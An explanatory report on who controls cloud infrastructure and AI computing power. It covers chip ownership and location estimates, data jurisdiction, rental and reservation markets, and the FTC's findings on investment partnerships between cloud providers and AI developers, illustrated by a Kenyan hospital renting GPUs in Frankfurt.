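# Control of cloud infrastructure and data location, and who gets to build and use advanced AI

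## The cloud, computing power and data that AI needs

Cloud computing is the renting of computers, storage and software over a network. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depends heavily on it, because building a large AI model takes many specialised chips and large amounts of data, and a few companies and states control most of both. Few hospitals, universities or start-ups own enough computing power (known as "compute") to build a large model, and most governments don't either, so they rent it.

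Control of cloud infrastructure raises the questions of who can get access to compute and data, and who gains power by granting it. TechRepublic's *Global Divide* reports that Vili Lehdonvirta, an Oxford researcher who maps the world's AI data centres, has compared future producers of compute with oil-producing countries, whose control of a critical resource has given them outsized influence. Owners of compute may have more control in one respect, because a buyer can store oil, but a customer who rents chips depends on their owner for every hour of use.

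### What a cloud provider sells

A cloud provider is a company that rents out computing, storage and software over a network. The largest, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), written for the US standards agency, sorts cloud services into three models. The same three layers appear in the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing on a proposed EU law of that name. At the infrastructure layer, the customer rents processing, storage or networking, often as a virtual machine, which is a share of a physical computer on which the customer installs its own operating system. At the platform layer, the provider supplies the tools and the customer brings its own application. At the application layer, the customer uses finished software, such as an office suite.

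Providers sell AI at all three layers: bare chips rented by the hour, a service that adapts or hosts a customer's model, and a chatbot in a browser. At each higher layer, the customer has less work to do and the provider takes over more of the handling of the customer's data.

Suppose a hospital group in Kenya wants a model that drafts clinical notes in the style its doctors use. It starts from an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour), so anyone with enough chips can run it. To tune this model on its patients' records, the group needs AI chips, which are processors designed for the arithmetic of AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, but Google has its tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon its Trainium chips. The group decides that eight of Nvidia's H100 chips for two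 weeks will be enough, and it rents them at the infrastructure layer from an American company.

A cloud customer first has to choose a region, a cluster of linked data centres in one area, usually named after a nearby city. The region determines which country the machines are in and which chips are available. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins surveyed all 187 regions of six large providers in October 2023. They found Nvidia's H100 chip in only nine, and 86 had no GPUs of the kinds they counted. Even where a region offers a chip, there may be few of them, and the providers keep the quantities secret.

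*The political geography of AI infrastructure*, an Oxford Internet Institute project that ran from 2023 to 2024, listed the seven places where Amazon housed one type of AI machine: three in the United States, plus Seoul, Tokyo, Frankfurt and Dublin. Researchers in most countries therefore had to send their data abroad to train a model on one. Nvidia once put the number of its GPUs in Africa at roughly 80, according to Computer Weekly's *AI's next compute layer is likely to come from outside Silicon Valley*. Cassava Technologies, an African company, is now installing 12,000 in five countries, including Kenya. A hospital there that has to use Frankfurt today, because nothing is nearer, might later be able to train a model without sending its data abroad.

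The hospital then books the chips. In a typical arrangement, offered by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud arm, a customer reserves chips up to eight weeks ahead for a fixed window of a day to several weeks and pays up front, according to ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*. When the window opens, the provider's software starts the virtual machines. It automatically places them close together on a fast network, according to AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML*. The hospital uploads its records and the model, runs the job, downloads the result and gives the chips back. Using chips over a network from another place, usually by renting them, is called remote access. It lets the hospital use the chips without bringing them to Kenya.

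Analysts compare sites that hold different kinds of chip using the H100-equivalent, which expresses other AI chips as a number of H100s with the same peak speed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI infrastructure from satellite images and permits, estimates that the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.475 million H100-equivalents. The unit is only a rough measure because, as Lehdonvirta and his colleagues point out, chips that excel at one task can do much worse at another, so two sites with the same total may differ in what they can do.

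### Training and inference

Training makes a model from data; inference runs the finished model for users. The two place quite different demands on hardware.

During training, software feeds the model text, images or sound in large batches. Each chip takes a slice of the batch and calculates how every parameter should change to reduce the model's errors on that slice. This list of adjustments is called the gradient. The chips then exchange and combine their gradients, and all make the same update to the model before the next batch begins. Mark Russinovich, a senior Microsoft engineer, explains in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that if any part of the process is slow, the rest of the chips sit idle until it catches up.

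Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical training run over 2,000 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), far larger than any run so far. Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model whose training details Epoch AI knew, took a little over 30 trillion. With 1.1 billion tokens in each batch, the hypothetical run needs about 1.8 million updates. To finish in 100 days, it must process each batch in under five seconds, and the exchange of gradients should take no more than a quarter of a second to avoid slowing the run noticeably. A good business internet connection could carry the gradients of a model with about 560 million parameters in a second, whereas Llama 4 Behemoth has 2 trillion parameters.

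This is why companies prefer vast single sites, but it is physically possible to spread the computing across distant ones. The same Epoch AI study describes 23 data centres linked by a private fibre-optic ring 4,800 kilometres long, which signals would cross in about 24 milliseconds. The network would cost some $410 million, under 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Microsoft has already linked its Atlanta site to one in Wisconsin with dedicated fibre, because land and power were too hard to find in a single spot. Epoch AI still expects companies to choose one campus where they can, since long links can fail and getting permits in several states takes work. Either design limits control to owners rich enough to build the sites and lay any cable between them.

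Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that, by the end of 2025, the largest models trained by volunteers pooling scattered machines over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than the leading models. These groups have found ways to exchange gradients less often and in compressed form, though this lowers quality somewhat, and their runs have grown about twentyfold a year. Epoch AI thinks such training is probably feasible at the largest scale but doubts that these groups will gather enough chips this decade. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts at a task, software scores them, and the scores guide the next update. Generating the attempts is easy to spread across many machines, and Prime Intellect, a start-up, used more than 800 scattered machines to do this for one of its models.

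Inference spreads out for the same reason. Each user's request is a separate small job that one chip or server can handle without waiting for thousands of others. According to the European Parliament's briefing, a small language model runs on an ordinary computer and a large one on a powerful server. Distance matters in another way, because users of a live service notice the lag. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* gives this as one reason why countries want the machines nearby even though anyone can reach them remotely.

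Inference can also take a lot of computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, which serves around a billion people, used about half of its compute in 2025 for inference and the rest for research and training. A country or company with modest hardware can run a good model for some users, but running it for everyone takes a large number of chips.

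The hospital's job lies between the two. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller, specialised dataset, so it follows the same cycle of batches and updates, but it uses few enough chips to fit in one machine.

### Where someone can exert control

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) divides control of a country's compute into three levels: how much of it is on the country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies whose chips they contain. Data is a fourth factor, because training AI requires data as well as chips.

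Territory is the most familiar basis for jurisdiction, which is a state's legal power over a place, a person or a company. A state has jurisdiction over any data centre within its borders, so it can, for instance, send inspectors or require a compliance check before anyone trains a model there. Its rules for machines abroad are harder to enforce, and other states may contest them.

The company is harder to identify, since the owner of the machines, the operator and the user may all be different. The operator is the company that runs a data centre day to day, whoever owns the land or the chips. SpaceXAI, for example, owns the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, and Epoch AI lists its user as Anthropic, a rival developer of AI models. A state may also claim jurisdiction over its own companies when they act abroad, which could affect many projects. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson,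 Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48% of them by value. The paper also warns against reading too much into a legal claim. Several governments can claim power over the same building, and which of them can compel the operator to act depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and treaties.

Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, make a similar point about the AI industry as a whole. They divide it into 137 elements, from helium to data centre capacity, and record where the suppliers have their headquarters and where the work takes place. Swiss companies supply nine elements, and the work for one of those takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts the work for four elements, and its companies supply one. They write that neither a supplier's headquarters nor the location of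 the work is enough by itself to establish government control.

When chips are sold, Nvidia decides whom to supply, and the US government decides which of Nvidia's chips may be exported to which countries. Both have less leverage after delivery, because someone else then holds the chips. Richardson and colleagues see regulating operators as the complement to these controls, because a government with authority over the operator can still impose rules on chips that went abroad years ago.

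The holder of the data can refuse to share it or share it on conditions. A government may limit that choice through data localisation, a legal requirement to store or process certain data inside the country. Concern about foreign operators has also created a market for the sovereign cloud, a cloud service designed to limit foreign legal or operational control over it. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI all sell some form of sovereign cloud, according to Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*. All five are American, so a buyer has reason to ask which kinds of foreign control each service limits.

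### What the hospital is exposed to

The hospital's project touches all four points: Kenyan data, German territory, an American operator and American chips.

| Who | Could read the records? | Could raise the price? | Could stop the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The American provider | Yes, if its staff misuse their access to the machines | Yes, at the next booking | Yes, by suspending the account |
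| The US government | Through a legal order to the provider | Indirectly, for example through tariffs on hardware | By forbidding the provider to serve the hospital |
| The German government | Through a legal order to the data centre | Indirectly, through taxes and energy charges | By an order to the data centre |
| The Kenyan government | Through the hospital | By taxing imported services | By forbidding the export of patient records |
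| The chip maker | Not in the ordinary course | Indirectly, by charging the provider more for new chips | Not once the provider has the chips |
| The developer of the original model | No | No | Not once the hospital has its copy |

The last row depends on the hospital having chosen an open-weight model. If it had sent its records to a model that the developer hosts, the developer could do all three.

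Encryption protects the records on the way to Frankfurt and on the disks there, and S&P Global's *Compute sovereignty* treats the management of encryption keys as crucial to the data owner's control. But the chips normally need readable data to calculate, so the records sit unencrypted in the machine's memory while the job runs. Some AI chips, including the H100, have a protected mode that blocks the provider's software from that memory, but the hospital then has to trust the chip maker's engineering instead. The US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data that an American provider controls wherever it is stored, and Chinese firms have a comparable duty to their state's intelligence services, as Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?* notes.

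Renting eight chips for 14 days, or 2,688 chip-hours, would cost the hospital about $12,700 at $4.72 an hour, the London rate in AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*. The provider cannot change that price once the hospital has paid, but it can charge more for the next booking. AWS charged $34.61 an hour in most regions for a machine with eight H200s, the H100's successor, before raising the price to $39.80 early in 2026. On 1 July it raised its reservation prices by about another 20%, citing supply and demand, according to Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026). The same machine now costs $47.76 an hour in Ohio, a rise of 38% within a year. If the hospital wants to move its records to a cheaper provider, it may also have to pay an egress fee, a charge for taking data out of a provider's cloud.

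The American provider or a German court could disrupt the hospital's work most before and during the two weeks of training in Frankfurt. Once the hospital has downloaded the tuned model, it can run it on its own server in Nairobi, where neither can easily switch it off. They regain leverage when the model needs more training to keep up with medicine, or when the hospital wants to serve more patients than its server can handle.

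## Who owns AI computing power and where it stands

A hospital looking for chips to rent will find a few large sellers, most of them American. The number depends on the measure. Market researchers add up what customers spend on cloud services, Epoch AI estimates how many chips each company owns, and a group at Oxford has mapped where providers locate their chips. The results differ partly because a company can sell cloud services on machines it does not own, or own many chips and rent out none.

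### What customers spend

Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimates every quarter what businesses spend on cloud infrastructure. Its total includes the infrastructure and platform layers, along with private clouds that a provider hosts for a single customer. In *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026), it estimated that Amazon had 28% of this spending in the second quarter of 2026, Microsoft 20% and Google 15%, for a combined 63%. It put the three companies' combined share of the public cloud, which covers only services that many customers share, at 67%.

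Amazon (26%), Microsoft (19%) and Google (16%) together held 61% of the cloud services market, worth $167.7 billion, in the third quarter of 2026, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Their combined share had risen slowly from 61% in the third quarter of 2023 to 63% two years later, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). Synergy says the rapid growth of neoclouds, young companies that mainly rent out AI chips, is reducing the shares of many established providers. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, gives 2% to CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, and 3% to SpaceX, which entered the ranking for the first time. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, expects many of the newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some to merge, so the leaders may regain their lost share.

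Alibaba has 4% of the world market. Huawei, Tencent, Baidu and China's three big telecoms companies have about 1% each, so the seven Chinese providers together hold roughly a tenth. SAP, a German software company with about 1%, is the only European company on Haranas's list.

These figures are only a rough guide to who owns AI computing power. Synergy estimates that AI services make up only about a third of the spending, and the rest pays for things like databases and storage. A company that uses its own chips earns no cloud revenue from them, so Meta, one of the largest owners of AI chips, does not appear. Anthropic has a 2% share because it sells access to its models at the platform layer, though it gets almost all of its compute from Google, Amazon and other providers.

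### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimate covers chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, measured in H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google owns the most, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total. Almost 4 million of those come from its own TPUs. Chinese companies together own just over 5% of the world total.

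No public register of AI chips exists, so Epoch AI uses company accounts to estimate who bought them. Most of the world's AI compute runs on Nvidia chips, and Nvidia tells investors roughly what share of its data centre revenue comes from its largest customers, usually about half. Epoch AI divides that share among the companies using estimates by analysts at Bloomberg and Omdia. For 2025, it estimates that Microsoft accounted for 21% of Nvidia's data centre revenue, Meta for 13%, Amazon and Google for 9% each, and Oracle for 7–8%.

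It then checks these shares against what each company spent on buildings and equipment. Analysts had put Meta at about 11% in 2024. If Meta's share had stayed there, Nvidia hardware would have become a smaller part of Meta's total investment in 2025, just as the company was rushing to build AI data centres. Epoch AI found that implausible and raised the figure.

Converting spending into chip counts also requires adjusting for the lower prices large customers pay. If they account for a fraction *h* of sales and get a discount *d*, each dollar they spend buys (1 − *hd*)/(1 − *d*) times as many chips as it would at the average price. With half the sales and a 10% discount, that is 0.95/0.90, or about 6% more chips. Epoch AI runs the whole calculation many times with slightly different inputs to get a range, which for Google's TPUs is 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents.

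Estimates of computing power can be checked better for CoreWeave, because it publishes the power capacity of its data centres. Epoch AI inferred from the 850 megawatts CoreWeave had at the end of 2025 that about 781,000 H100-equivalents were in operation. At typical rental prices, those chips would have earned about $4.9 billion over the year, and CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion in revenue.

The estimate is much weaker for some other companies. Epoch AI had only one analyst's figure for Oracle's purchases in 2024, and for AMD's customers in 2025 it extrapolated from 2024 estimates. Even the figures for well-covered companies are uncertain. Omdia estimated that Meta bought 224,000 of Nvidia's H100-generation chips in 2024, while Meta had announced plans to buy 340,000 and never said whether it did. Nvidia books a sale when the hardware reaches its direct customer, often a server maker, and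 weeks or months may pass before the chips are in use. About a quarter of all Nvidia compute belongs to owners Epoch AI cannot list in full, including dozens of neoclouds and the national projects that Nvidia markets as "sovereign AI".

The Chinese total leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and chips that reached China in breach of US export controls. Epoch AI separately estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Its figures imply a world total of around 20 million, so adding the smuggled chips would raise China's share to between 7% and 13%. That would be a large increase, but China's share would still be smaller than Google's.

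Epoch AI also assigns every TPU to Google and every Trainium chip to Amazon. That rule is getting harder to defend because, according to IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026), Google has agreed to supply TPUs through Oracle and Crux AI for use in other companies' data centres. Oracle's TPU purchases would not change the five companies' total, but sales to smaller firms would lower it.

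*Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of the $107.6 billion of data centre equipment that Nvidia sold in its latest quarter, or 56%. Epoch AI attributes around 60% of the Nvidia compute already in use to five companies. If Nvidia's hyperscaler figure covers the same five, its sales are slowly diluting their share of Nvidia compute. Their share of all AI computing power will then rise above its end-of-2025 level of 71% only if Google's and Amazon's own chips more than make up for this.

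Companies that own AI chips may not own the data centres that house them. Hyperscalers now lease 52 gigawatts of data centre capacity and own 39, up from 37 and 30 a year earlier, according to InfoCom's *Ξεπέρασε το σύνολο του 2025 η ισχύς των data centers* (2026), which cites the analysts DatacenterHawk. Only 1.8% of the capacity that landlords offer worldwide is vacant, down from 3.5%, so a newcomer that can afford chips may still have nowhere to install them.

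### Where the machines stand

In October 2023, Lehdonvirta and colleagues made the first attempt to map the AI chips that anyone can rent from a public cloud. They checked the websites and customer interfaces of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, and noted for each cloud region whether a customer could rent any of five Nvidia chips: the H100, the older A100 and V100, and two versions made for the Chinese market. They also interviewed ten people from policy, research and the providers, mainly to explain the pattern of availability.

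Thirty-nine countries had at least one cloud region, and 30 of those had GPUs. The researchers sorted the countries by the best chip on offer:

- **Compute North** had A100s or H100s, the chips best suited to training. The United States and China had them, and so did 15 other countries, including Japan, Germany and India.
- **Compute South** had only V100s, which date from 2017 and can still run finished models. Its 13 countries included Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa.
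- **Compute Desert** was everywhere else, including all the world's poorer countries and some rich ones. The United Arab Emirates had three cloud regions and no GPUs in any of them.

Despite their names, the groups do not quite divide rich countries from poor ones. Compute South included Switzerland and Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips. Taiwan was included because its one cloud region with GPUs offered only V100s.

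The researchers thought only governments in Compute North were well placed to check models before training. In their view, governments in Compute South could decide which finished models ran on local machines, but would have little say over how developers built them.

US export controls explain why China had no H100s, but not why Brazil had none. One interviewee assumed that new chips reached North America first. If so, more countries should get them over time. Another thought providers preferred a few very large training sites, because few customers train large models and those who do can send their work abroad with little loss of speed. In that case the early American lead could last, though inference chips, which work best near users, would still spread more evenly.

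The method counts regions rather than chips, which is a serious limit. A region with a few dozen old GPUs counts the same as one with thousands of new ones, which is how China came out ahead of the United States, with 27 GPU regions to 22. The researchers also left out Google's TPUs. The experts they interviewed expected a count of chips to widen the American lead.

A later census by the same group added three European providers, Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the researchers found 225 cloud regions, 132 of them with AI chips, in 33 countries. Of those countries, 24 had hardware for training and nine only for inference. Brazil was the only one in South America, and South Africa the only one in Africa.

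That looks like a decline, since Argentina, Chile and Peru each had a region with V100s in 2023. China's count also fell, from 27 to 22. The most likely reason is that the researchers had become stricter about which chips to count, so the two censuses do not reliably show which countries gained or lost.

Six large cloud providers opened 15 new regions in 2025, up from eight the year before, according to S&P Global (2026). Amazon opened regions in Mexico, New Zealand, Taiwan and Thailand, and Microsoft in Austria, though a new region may not contain any AI chips. The United States and China still hold most of the cloud zones equipped for AI, while emerging economies have 17%, according to OECD findings reported in Pulso's *Empresas aumentan inversión en infraestructura nube por IA en 2026* (2026). Governments are trying to change this. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index kept by the American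 think tank CNAS, lists more national AI infrastructure projects from the first quarter of 2026 than from all of 2024, though most of the investment is in the Middle East and East Asia.

### Who runs them

*AI Compute Sovereignty*, the paper behind the later census, also covers which companies own the data centres and which make the chips. The table shows the census regions that contain AI chips, grouped by location and by the provider's nationality. The provider figures come from The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*.

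| | AI regions on its territory | AI regions its companies run |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | 87 |
| China | 22 | 39 |
| Europe (territory: EU only) | 27 | 6 |
| Rest of the world | 57 | 0 |

The EU has 27 regions, slightly more than the United States. European companies run only six regions in total, so American and Chinese companies run at least 21 of those in the EU. The zero in the last row is partly due to the method, because the researchers included only American, Chinese and European providers. They accept that smaller local companies may add meaningfully to a country's compute. Under their definition, the highest level of sovereignty requires data centres at home run by a domestic provider, and only the United States, China and a handful of European countries reach it.

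Chinese providers run 30% of the regions with AI chips, but Chinese companies own about 5% of the world's AI compute, so many of these regions must be small or run on old chips.

Richardson and colleagues surveyed data centre projects of every kind outside the United States, not only those of the big cloud providers. In 2024 they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any sovereign compute projects, such as data centres, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. They then read the sources themselves, and searched by hand where the tool found nothing. They found 775 existing and planned projects, worth $360 billion, in 123 countries. Because the question used the word "sovereign", the search may have picked up government-backed projects more readily than ordinary commercial ones.

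American companies account for 48% of the investment but 18% of the projects, because their projects are unusually large. Their share of the investment is 56% among projects with a reported AI purpose. Chinese companies account for 8% of all projects and 5% of the investment, most of it inside China. Chinese companies were the only operators the researchers could identify in eight countries, while American companies were the only ones in 26. Domestic operators account for 11% of the investment.

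The researchers could not identify an operator for another 36%, so the American share could be well above 48%. It is 75% without those projects.

The researchers weighted projects by investment because few owners publish how many chips they have. Investment is a rough substitute for chip counts. Bulk buyers get more chips for their money, and wages and import costs differ between countries, so a billion dollars may buy much more compute in one place than in another. Some of the investment may never turn into compute, since 12% of the projects had already run into trouble such as delays, cancellations or a lack of customers. Information on Chinese data centres is also scarce.

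From these figures they estimate how much of the world's compute the United States might have some legal claim over. They take Synergy's estimate that 54% of capacity is on American soil and add 48% of the remaining 46%, which gives 76%. But Synergy's 54% covers only the data centres of hyperscalers, which are disproportionately American, and the 48% includes projects not yet built. The 76% is better read as a sign that American reach extends well beyond American territory than as a measurement.

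### Germany, Kenya and China

Germany had five cloud regions in 2023, two of them with GPUs, and all of them fall under German law. But the Frankfurt machines that the Kenyan hospital rents belong to an American company. Hetzner and Deutsche Telekom are German, and Deutsche Telekom is building a "sovereign" AI cloud with Nvidia, so even a German-run alternative relies on an American chip maker.

Kenya had no cloud region in the 2023 census, and the later census found AI chips in only one African country, South Africa. Yet Richardson and colleagues found both American and Chinese operators in Kenya, because they also counted data centres that aren't part of a large cloud region and may not have AI chips. If Cassava's installation goes ahead, Kenya will have AI chips run by an African operator, though made by Nvidia.

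For China, the answer to all three questions is yes. Its companies run data centres at home and at least 17 AI regions outside the mainland. It is also the only country besides the United States with AI chips from domestic suppliers, according to Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, which estimates that American chip makers supply over 95% of the world's AI accelerators. Helped by tighter US export controls, Huawei has recently overtaken Nvidia as China's largest source of AI compute, at least by rated speed. But all the AI compute that Chinese companies are known to own comes to about a fifth of Google's.

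## How AI developers obtain computing power

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, probably used more AI compute at the end of 2025 than any other developer, but it owned almost none of that compute. A developer can buy chips, rent them by the hour, reserve them for months or years, or take investment from a cloud provider and spend the money on that provider's cloud. The choice affects who bears the risk of idle or outdated chips and how soon the developer gets chips in a shortage.

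### Who uses the chips

In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of the compute that five leading developers used for research, training and inference. It gives a median for each, and a range that it thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true figure.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used, December 2025 | 90% range | Where the chips came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
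| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Its parent company, Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Mostly its parent company, Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mostly its parent company, SpaceX |

These figures differ from the amount of computing power each company owns because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, while Google and Meta own far more than their AI labs use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains the calculation for Google, which owned about 5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that only 69% of them, or about 3.4 million, were running, because installing chips takes time. Google has said that around half of its AI compute went to Google Cloud, which rents chips to outsiders and also runs Google's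 Gemini models for businesses. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind used 35% of the Cloud half and 57% of the other half. That gives DeepMind 46% of the running chips, or about 1.58 million. The range is so wide because Epoch AI has little direct evidence for the 35% and 57% figures.

Meta also divides its chips between its AI lab and other work, using many of them to choose the posts and advertisements that people see on Facebook and Instagram. It does not publish the lab's share, but Epoch AI estimates it at about half.

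The figure for OpenAI is firmer because the company disclosed that it was using data centres with a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted this capacity into a number of chips by assuming that OpenAI's suppliers bought the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling at the time. It also made a second estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion and typical rental prices, and got 1.64 million chips, which is close to the first.

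The 1.4-gigawatt figure for Anthropic's power comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. OpenAI had a reason to understate its rival's capacity, yet Anthropic's reported cloud spending suggests an even lower number. Anthropic spent $6.8 billion in 2025, 42% of OpenAI's bill, while the memo puts its power at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. The difference may be because Anthropic added most of its chips late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI paid for Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that one Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, so a total of around a million for Anthropic is plausible.

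Microsoft, Amazon and Google also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers, and it is debatable whether that computing power should count as the developer's or the cloud company's. Epoch AI includes it in its estimate of Anthropic's computing power, because Anthropic pays for the chips, but probably leaves it out of its estimate for OpenAI, which doesn't. Epoch AI thinks that including or excluding it could change either estimate by 10–25%.

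### Buying chips

A company that buys chips bears the risk that they will lose value. One H100 cost $25,000 to $35,000 in July 2026, not including a server, according to Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), a price guide by a company that rents out chips. Owners often spread that cost over six years in their accounts. In 2025 many financial analysts thought six years was far too optimistic because Nvidia kept releasing better chips, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). SemiAnalysis, a research firm, sells price data and helps AI companies find chips to rent, so it has an interest in this market.

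By October 2026, even the A100, a chip from 2020, cost more to rent than it had in January, according to figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Early buyers have gained from the chip shortage, but anyone who buys now risks the shortage ending. SpaceX has borrowed $40 billion to buy chips and expand its data centres, according to its chief executive, Elon Musk.

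In return, the owner decides who gets the chips. Google can choose how many go to DeepMind and how many to cloud customers, which include DeepMind's competitor Anthropic. But an owner doesn't always put its own models first. According to Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, Musk reportedly told SpaceX's engineers to care more about revenue per chip than about scores on AI tests. In December 2026 he publicly asked other companies to rent chips to SpaceX for running its chatbot, Grok. IBTimes UK's *Actually Online Right Now* quotes him as saying he wanted to reserve for training the part of Colossus 2 that SpaceX had not rented out.

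### Renting by the hour

With hourly rental, known as on-demand, the provider bears the risk because it pays for the chips even when no one is using them, and the customer can leave at any time.

Customers may find no chips to rent. SemiAnalysis explains that providers seldom change their hourly prices, cutting them when too many chips sit idle and raising them when all of them have been in use for a while. In a shortage, chips therefore run out before the price has risen enough to make anyone give theirs up. When SemiAnalysis looked for as few as 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half of the providers it asked had none. Customers who already had on-demand chips kept them, and some rented out part of what they had.

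In a shortage, customers who commit for years give a provider more certain income than those who rent by the hour. Hourly customers, many of them start-ups, are therefore served last.

### Reserving chips for months or years

Contracts of six months or more make up most of the rental market by value. The Kenyan hospital's two-week booking is at the short end. AI start-ups usually reserve chips for one to three years. The largest developers sign for four or five years, often for blocks of 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's recent GB300 chips, and have a say in the design of the cluster.

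A long contract moves much of the risk to the customer, which has promised to pay even if prices fall or its product fails. The provider could still lose money if the customer goes bankrupt, and so could the banks, because neoclouds borrow heavily to buy chips and use these contracts to get the loans. SemiAnalysis wrote in July 2026 that most banks still want a customer or guarantor with an investment-grade credit rating. For instance, *The Pump Before the Dump* (Waters, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that two banks are arranging a $4.5 billion loan to CoreWeave tied to its contract with Meta. CoreWeave's own bonds yield about 18%, which means investors see a real chance of losing their money, so the banks are relying on Meta's ability to pay.

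A developer without Meta's credit can get chips through a hyperscaler. The hyperscaler signs the contract with the neocloud, rents the chips to the developer, and keeps part of the revenue in return for the use of its credit. The neocloud gets a cheaper loan because its contract is with the hyperscaler. The developer then depends on both the hyperscaler and the neocloud that runs the machines.

Providers serve these long-term customers first. By April 2026, customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Large developers were also renewing their contracts for older chips, some until 2028, so few of those chips came back on the market. Providers could also ask for more money up front, and some customers agreed to pay over 20% of a contract of four years or more in advance. *Chasing the AI cloud in Europe*, a study published by the Friedrich Ebert Foundation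 in Germany, argues that AI chips reach customers through existing sales networks, in which the hyperscalers have the advantage, rather than through a single open market for AI compute.

### Investment that comes back as cloud spending

Some cloud providers own part of the AI developers they supply. Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI by late 2024, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion. These figures come from press reports and company statements collected in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a January 2025 staff report from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law. The FTC had ordered all five companies to hand over contracts and internal documents, and the published report has the most sensitive details blacked out.

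The staff called the basic arrangement "circular spending". The developer takes the provider's money and promises to spend a large part of it on the provider's cloud. Anthropic promised Amazon at least $4 billion over five years and Google at least $3 billion, more than Google had invested.

If a provider invests $4 billion and the developer spends all of it renting the provider's chips, the provider gets its cash back and keeps a stake in the developer. In effect, it has paid for the stake with time on its chips. The chips cost money to buy and run, but if the developer fails, the provider can rent them to others or use them itself, as one provider noted in its internal documents. The provider's risk is therefore smaller than the investment suggests. The developer gets money and chips that it might not find elsewhere, in exchange for part of its future profits and some of its freedom to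 choose a supplier.

Partners also get early access to computing power. The staff found that some partners received much larger discounts than certain advertised ones, though they could not tell whether other big customers had negotiated similar prices. In 2020 Microsoft built a supercomputer solely for OpenAI that was among the five largest publicly known in the world.

The contracts gave the providers more than revenue:

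- **Exclusivity.** OpenAI had to use Microsoft as its only cloud provider. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model through its own service before the model was on its partner's cloud, or keep a better version for its own customers.
- **Consultation.** At least one partnership gave the provider's executives a chance to advise the developer, and at least one gave the provider advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024.
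- **Information.** Providers could see the developers' models, training methods, finances and customer numbers, to varying degrees. One planned to train its own models on its partner's output. Another wrote that the partnership gave it a view several years ahead of what hardware AI would need.

Asked in 2023 about the possibility that OpenAI might disappear, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said, "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data".

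The staff feared three kinds of harm. A provider that owns part of one developer might hold back chips from that developer's competitors. The spending promises and exclusivity terms might turn the developers into permanent customers. Microsoft, Amazon and Google also build their own AI models, so they might use what they learned from their partners to compete with them.

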